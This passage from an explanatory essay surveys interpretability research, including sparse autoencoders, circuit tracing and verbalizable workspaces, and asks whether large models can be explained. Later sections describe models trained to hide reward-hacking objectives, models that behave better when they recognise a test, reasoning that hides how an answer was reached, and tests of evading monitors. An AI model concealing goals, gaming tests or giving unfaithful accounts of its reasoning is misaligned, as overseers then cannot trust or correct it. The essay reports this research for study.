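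ARC doesn't require people to be able to read the explanations either. Its explanations would be mathematical rather than written in natural language, and it hopes an algorithm will find them, perhaps by adjusting millions of numbers while the network is being trained. ARC calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not count as "interpretability". If it worked, the limits of human memory and reading speed would no longer matter. People would only need to understand the question, such as how likely the system is to produce a certain kind of harmful output, and have grounds to trust the method. But the result would be an estimate, not a proof, and it could be badly wrong if the search missed a pattern in the network.

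### Networks trained to be readable

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

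One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model locates the opening mark, copies the positive or negative value from that position, and uses it to choose the closing mark.

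Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This partial explanation led Gao and colleagues to a fault that nobody had been looking for. They realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then leave out a bracket. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

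Each circuit explains only one choice in one kind of text. The researchers worked through only three by hand, picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

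Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers haven't managed to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the internal values of the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. They consider this result preliminary.

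*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Other researchers leave the model as it is and look for a better way to divide up its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method based on the minimum description length principle, by which the best description of some data is the shortest. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, aiming to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few as possible on any one input. A long description of the whole network can then yield a short description of each thing it does.

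The early results came from toy networks whose structure the researchers already knew. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, found components that closely matched the separate computations in small networks with 100 input features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) applied an improved method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found that the model's weights split into about 10,000 parts that are ever used, and that the model uses an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, to process one position in a text.

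The whole description is still more than half as long as the weights. Each part consists of two lists of at least 768 numbers, so 10,000 parts take up at least 15 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. The description of a single step is much shorter, but its 205 parts are still far more than the handful of interacting variables that a person can keep in mind. If each part had an accurate ten-word label, the full list would be as long as a novel, which people could read. It is an open question whether such labels could be accurate.

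Braun and colleagues also worried that researchers might mistake a convenient story for the real mechanism. Researchers usually test an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out and seeing whether the behaviour remains. Braun's team made this test stricter by searching for the combination of supposedly irrelevant parts whose removal does the most damage, similar to the worst-case assumption in a compact proof about whatever the proof leaves out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, their forum post about the work, argues that the results cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

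The researchers consider the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). That is still a forecast, and Llama-3.1-405B has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the model they took apart.

### Predicting larger models from small ones

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how long an explanation of it has to be. A few lines explain most of what an addition network with 225,000 weights does, while nobody has explained the network with 432. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Nanda and colleagues left one layer unexplained and ARC would not have accepted that. But extrapolating explanation length from such cases to a model with a trillion weights would be a mistake.

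The successes are also a selected group. Researchers chose addition, finding the largest number and closing a quotation partly because people can state the rule for each in a sentence. The results prove that training can produce a mechanism that people can describe, and that the description can survive demanding tests. They don't show how much of a large model's work is done by such mechanisms. Much of what a language model has learned consists of arbitrary facts, and the small networks contain almost none.

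Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers fully understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding the large ones. This is plausible if "full" means accounting for every weight. But a large model may solve the same task in a more orderly way than a network with 16 neurons, which has to use each neuron for several purposes at once. Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model larger, while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, made it both more capable and easier to understand. ARC's failures so far also don't prove that the small networks can't be explained, since few people have tried and no theorem about description length rules out explaining a page of numbers.

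Gao and colleagues mention the gloomier possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Results from small networks trained on simple tasks can't rule this out. Researchers would have to look for simple descriptions in large models and measure how much of the behaviour they cover.

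## Studies of large models

Researchers need suitable units before they can describe what happens inside a large language model. Single neurons make poor units because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept by a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to separate the patterns in a model's activity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes its two parts. The encoder converts the numbers that make up the model's activity at one layer into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original numbers by adding up a fixed pattern for each active feature. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and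 the use of many features at once. If training succeeds, a few dozen active features represent thousands of numbers, and people can label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

### How much the features capture

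Researchers can test such a description by replacing the model's original activity with the rebuilt version and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4 in 2024, using 16 million features. The log loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same work produced a formula for how the reconstruction error falls as the number of features grows. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) restates it:

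error = A / n^α + B

Here n is the number of features in the dictionary, and A, α and B depend on how many of them may be active at once. A larger dictionary shrinks only the first term. If α were 0.1, halving that term would take about a thousand times as many features. B is the error that would remain however large the dictionary was. Researchers can reduce B by allowing more active features, but then the description of each step gets longer. OpenAI fitted the formula to a single layer of one model, so the numbers may differ for other layers or models.

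Larger models seem harder to describe with sparse autoencoders. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes. Each dictionary had eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and 64 features could be active at once. The reconstruction error still grew with model size.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the concepts the model uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in a very simple case, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activity without error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends separately measuring reconstruction, sparsity, meaning and the effect on the model's predictions.

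The case is like that of a walker who only goes north or south. A walk of 1 km north is the sum of 2.9 km in a direction 80° east of north and 2.9 km in a direction 80° west of north. Two features that point almost due east and almost due west can therefore describe the walk perfectly. So can two that point almost straight up and almost straight down, though these are nearly perpendicular to the first pair. If a researcher tested one of the east-west features by removing it, the walker would end up 2.9 km from the right place, although no part of the original walk went east or west.

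A single feature pointing north would describe the walk more briefly, so a strong enough preference for few features would rule out the odd pairs. But nobody knows how few features are enough to describe a real model.

### Tracing a single answer

Features show what a model represents at a given point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out to trace the steps. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. The researchers replaced the layers of neurons with a network of features trained to imitate them, and kept the original attention layers. They call the result a replacement model.

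An 18-layer language model and a replacement model with 10 million features agreed on the most likely next word in half of the tests. The tests left out words that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher or lower. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active at each position in the text. The error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, with 30 million features, of which 235 were active at a time. Adding features improved the replacements, but with diminishing returns.

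The replacement is no shorter than the model it explains. Each feature needs one number for each of its inputs and outputs. If the activity at each layer consisted of 4,000 numbers (Anthropic hasn't published the figure), 30 million features would take at least 240 billion numbers. A list with a ten-word label for each feature would be far shorter, but would still take almost two and a half years to read without a break.

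For one answer to one prompt, the explanation can be much shorter. Ameisen and colleagues construct what they call an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention and its activity.
2. They run the replacement with the recorded attention, and at each layer they add back whatever the features got wrong. Nobody can interpret these corrections, called error nodes, but they make the output match the original's exactly.
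3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. They drop the features that matter least, and group those with similar meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The exact match proves nothing about the features, because the error nodes guarantee it. The evidence comes from the interventions.

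The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

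So the model does work out the state first, at least in part, but the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. The explanation "It identifies the state and then recalls the capital" therefore correctly describes one route to the answer but omits a parallel one.

How much a graph leaves out depends on how far the researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, roughly the share of important influences in the graph that come from identified features or the prompt rather than from error nodes or pruned features. The table gives the scores for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

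| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is the kind of trade-off between length and accuracy that Rao describes with his two curves, measured on one answer from a real model. Even the shortest version has far more parts than a person can keep in mind, so the researchers group the nodes. The score is also the same whether a label is correct or wrong.

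### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate about prompts they chose, and it doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the failures have known causes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that it answered B because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. Anthropic has since extended the method to attention. In another case, the model refused a request, written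 in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

The replacement may also get the right result by a different mechanism from the original model's. When the researchers changed a feature, the replacement predicted the effect on the original model reasonably well one layer later, but much less well over many layers.

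A larger dictionary can make the description more accurate but less general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew.

Addition allows a comparison with the small networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses more than one procedure to add 36 and 59. Some features estimate the size of the answer, others determine that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and the model combines the results. Each of these rules is easy to state, but there are very many. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition, although there are only 10,000 possible two-digit additions. This is evidence against the hope that a large model will do a simple task in a simple way, although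 a different choice of features might give a shorter description.

Others can now check such results on open models. Anthropic announced the release of its software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Thoughts in single words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to explain part of a model's activity using the model's own vocabulary, without training a dictionary. For each word and each layer, the researchers calculate which direction in the model's activity makes it more likely to say that word, now or later in the text. They average the results over a thousand texts so that the direction reflects a general readiness to say the word rather than the word's role in one sentence.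 They can then list the words whose directions are most active at any moment.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. At the intermediate layers, the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

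Typically about 25 words are active at a time. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 words, specifying 25 of them takes about 330 bits, whereas the activity itself consists of thousands of numbers. The words account for at most 10% of the variation in the activity. Judged by reconstruction error, the list is a very poor explanation, far worse than a sparse autoencoder's. It does much better as an abstraction, which only has to be sufficient for answering certain questions correctly.

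The researchers tested this by finding the pattern for an unspoken concept another way, from the model's average activity over texts that implied it. They split each pattern into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part was much smaller, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they held the relevant word directions fixed. So for these questions, the small part of the activity that people can read affected the answers most.

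For other questions, the list of words hardly matters. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone relying on the list of words would have predicted the first two results correctly and the third incorrectly.

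The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. When they used the widest band, the model failed almost every question that needed an intermediate step but did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and on judging whether a review was positive. They call the readable part a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information is available to many processes in the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

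The evidence for a workspace shared by many processes is more mixed. In one experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital or its main language. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The method's readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and it detects only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from models whose internals only Anthropic can examine.

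A list of words can also be ambiguous. "Fake" might refer to the user's story, a document or the whole conversation. Other tools use a second language model trained to describe the activity in full sentences, which are easier to read but harder to trust. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a description, and that the second model can add content that was absent from the first model's activity. Like the split-brain patients' explanations, such a description may be fluent and wrong, so people have to test it by intervening on the activity.

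### Searching for planted goals

Researchers train models to have a hidden fault and ask others to find it. This tests how well people can detect dangers in a model they only partly understand.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and cleverly chosen prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model. The experiment shows that people can find a hidden objective in a model they mostly don't understand.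 It can't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same kind of model with attribution graphs. They were surprised to find that features for the flaws were active in every conversation, including those with nothing to exploit. Gurnee and colleagues report that "reward" and "bias" appear among the active words in a model trained this way, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the models had learned. Someone who didn't would have had to notice the revealing words among many others.

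Automated audits allow larger samples. In July 2025, Anthropic gave an AI agent the task that the four teams had attempted. It identified the objective in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations. AuditBench, published in 2026, contains 56 models with planted behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. An automated auditor investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with tools that only sent prompts and examined the replies.

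This is the fairest of these comparisons, and it doesn't favour interpretability. But planted behaviours may be easier to provoke with prompts than faults that arise by themselves, particularly if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. To examine that possibility before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns that accompany the recognition of a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the workspace. Testers without access to the model's internals can make a test more realistic, but they can't suppress these patterns directly.

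Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that simple steering was more effective than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on test recognition. Steering means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the model's activity. Researchers can find a suitable direction without a dictionary of millions of features by comparing the model's average activity on two sets of texts, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests.

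An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss the computation that matters for safety, so a clean result should change people's minds only a little. An audit is even more likely to miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs, such as the hidden trigger in the coding assistant.

### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a sort of explanation, and the easiest kind to read, but it is faithful only if the model reaches its answer the way the text describes.

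Lindsey and colleagues traced a case where a model's written reasoning didn't match how it reached its result. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a calculation that was too hard for it and mentioned having got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model needed the value before that step. It wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated this, and nothing in the written steps suggested otherwise. The attribution graph shows that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4.

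In another study from 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the right answer into questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so a person reading the reasoning would usually have missed why the model gave its answer.

A model could answer these questions without writing much down. When a task is too hard for that, the model has to rely partly on its written steps, and there is evidence that it does. Removing the most active words from the workspace of Claude Sonnet 4.5 harmed its answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its workspace. The text may therefore be most informative about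 long and difficult plans, which people would also most want to know about. But the result doesn't show that the text contains everything relevant, or that later models will keep writing in a form that people can follow.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes.

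### What to aim for

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the underlying assumption is wrong. They think models this large resist compression into terms people can grasp. They note that Google DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after its researchers found that a simple classifier trained on the raw activity recognised harmful requests better than one that used the autoencoders' features.

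This is close to the four-step argument, but Hendrycks and Hiscott don't conclude that people can learn nothing about a model from its activity. They would rather start from large-scale patterns across the network than build up an account from small parts. The swaps of Texas for California and of "spider" for "ant" are evidence against the claim that looking inside a model yields no insight, but the size of the replacement models supports their doubts about a complete account.

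*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues for a similar position from computational irreducibility. If an advanced system's interactions with its environment are irreducible, studying its fine detail will not predict them faster than running the system. Coarse models might still make reliable predictions about a limited range of questions, as they do for many cellular automata.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a safety-related task on which they can measure success. They should start with the simplest methods, including prompting the model and reading its reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead"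 and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more hopeful in an April 2025 essay. He thought people might have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. ARC is still trying to explain networks in full.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the pragmatic approach because a project that has to beat simple baselines on a task will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A reader's reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the uses of the most important discoveries are hard to foresee, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. That is true, but it would justify almost any research. A better reason to continue the ambitious programme is that people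 may need it to establish that a model has no hidden faults.

### Alien concepts

The disagreement partly depends on how the concepts inside models change as they become more capable. Chris Olah, a founder of the field and a co-author of the work on attribution graphs, conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, and that somewhat better ones are harder because they have only muddled versions of the concepts they need. He also conjectured that models' concepts become clearer and more like ours as they approach human ability, but that beyond human level, models find concepts people don't have and become harder to understand again. Evan Hubinger published the conjecture in 2019.

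There is some evidence for the middle of this curve. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same internal features for different languages more often than a smaller, less capable model does. A feature for "small" that works in English, French and Chinese is closer to the human concept than a separate feature for each language. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than those of the 18-layer model. The Pythia results, in which larger models had larger reconstruction errors, don't contradict this, because a model can have clearer concepts and also more of them than a dictionary can hold.

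Neither comparison tests the conjecture beyond human level, where it matters most for a superintelligent system. Amodei mentions that AI systems predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people often find hard to understand, as Olah would expect. He adds that interpretability research has begun to make some of these patterns clearer. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also seem to have learned a few concepts new to chess, but the researchers had selected concepts that could be taught.

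The workspace method can't settle the matter, because it finds only concepts that have a word. An alien concept would be in the 90% or more of the activity that lies outside the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues examined features there, most concerned grammar and other routine processing. This suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity outside the workspace is largely mundane, if the features were labeled correctly.

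The labels researchers give to a model's features are least reliable for unfamiliar concepts. Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues first mislabeled one feature as "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed it in their examples. The feature in fact responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find the error because they could run all 10,000 two-digit additions and see when the feature was active. Nobody can list every input for a concept that no person has, so people might never suspect a wrong label based on a few familiar-looking examples.
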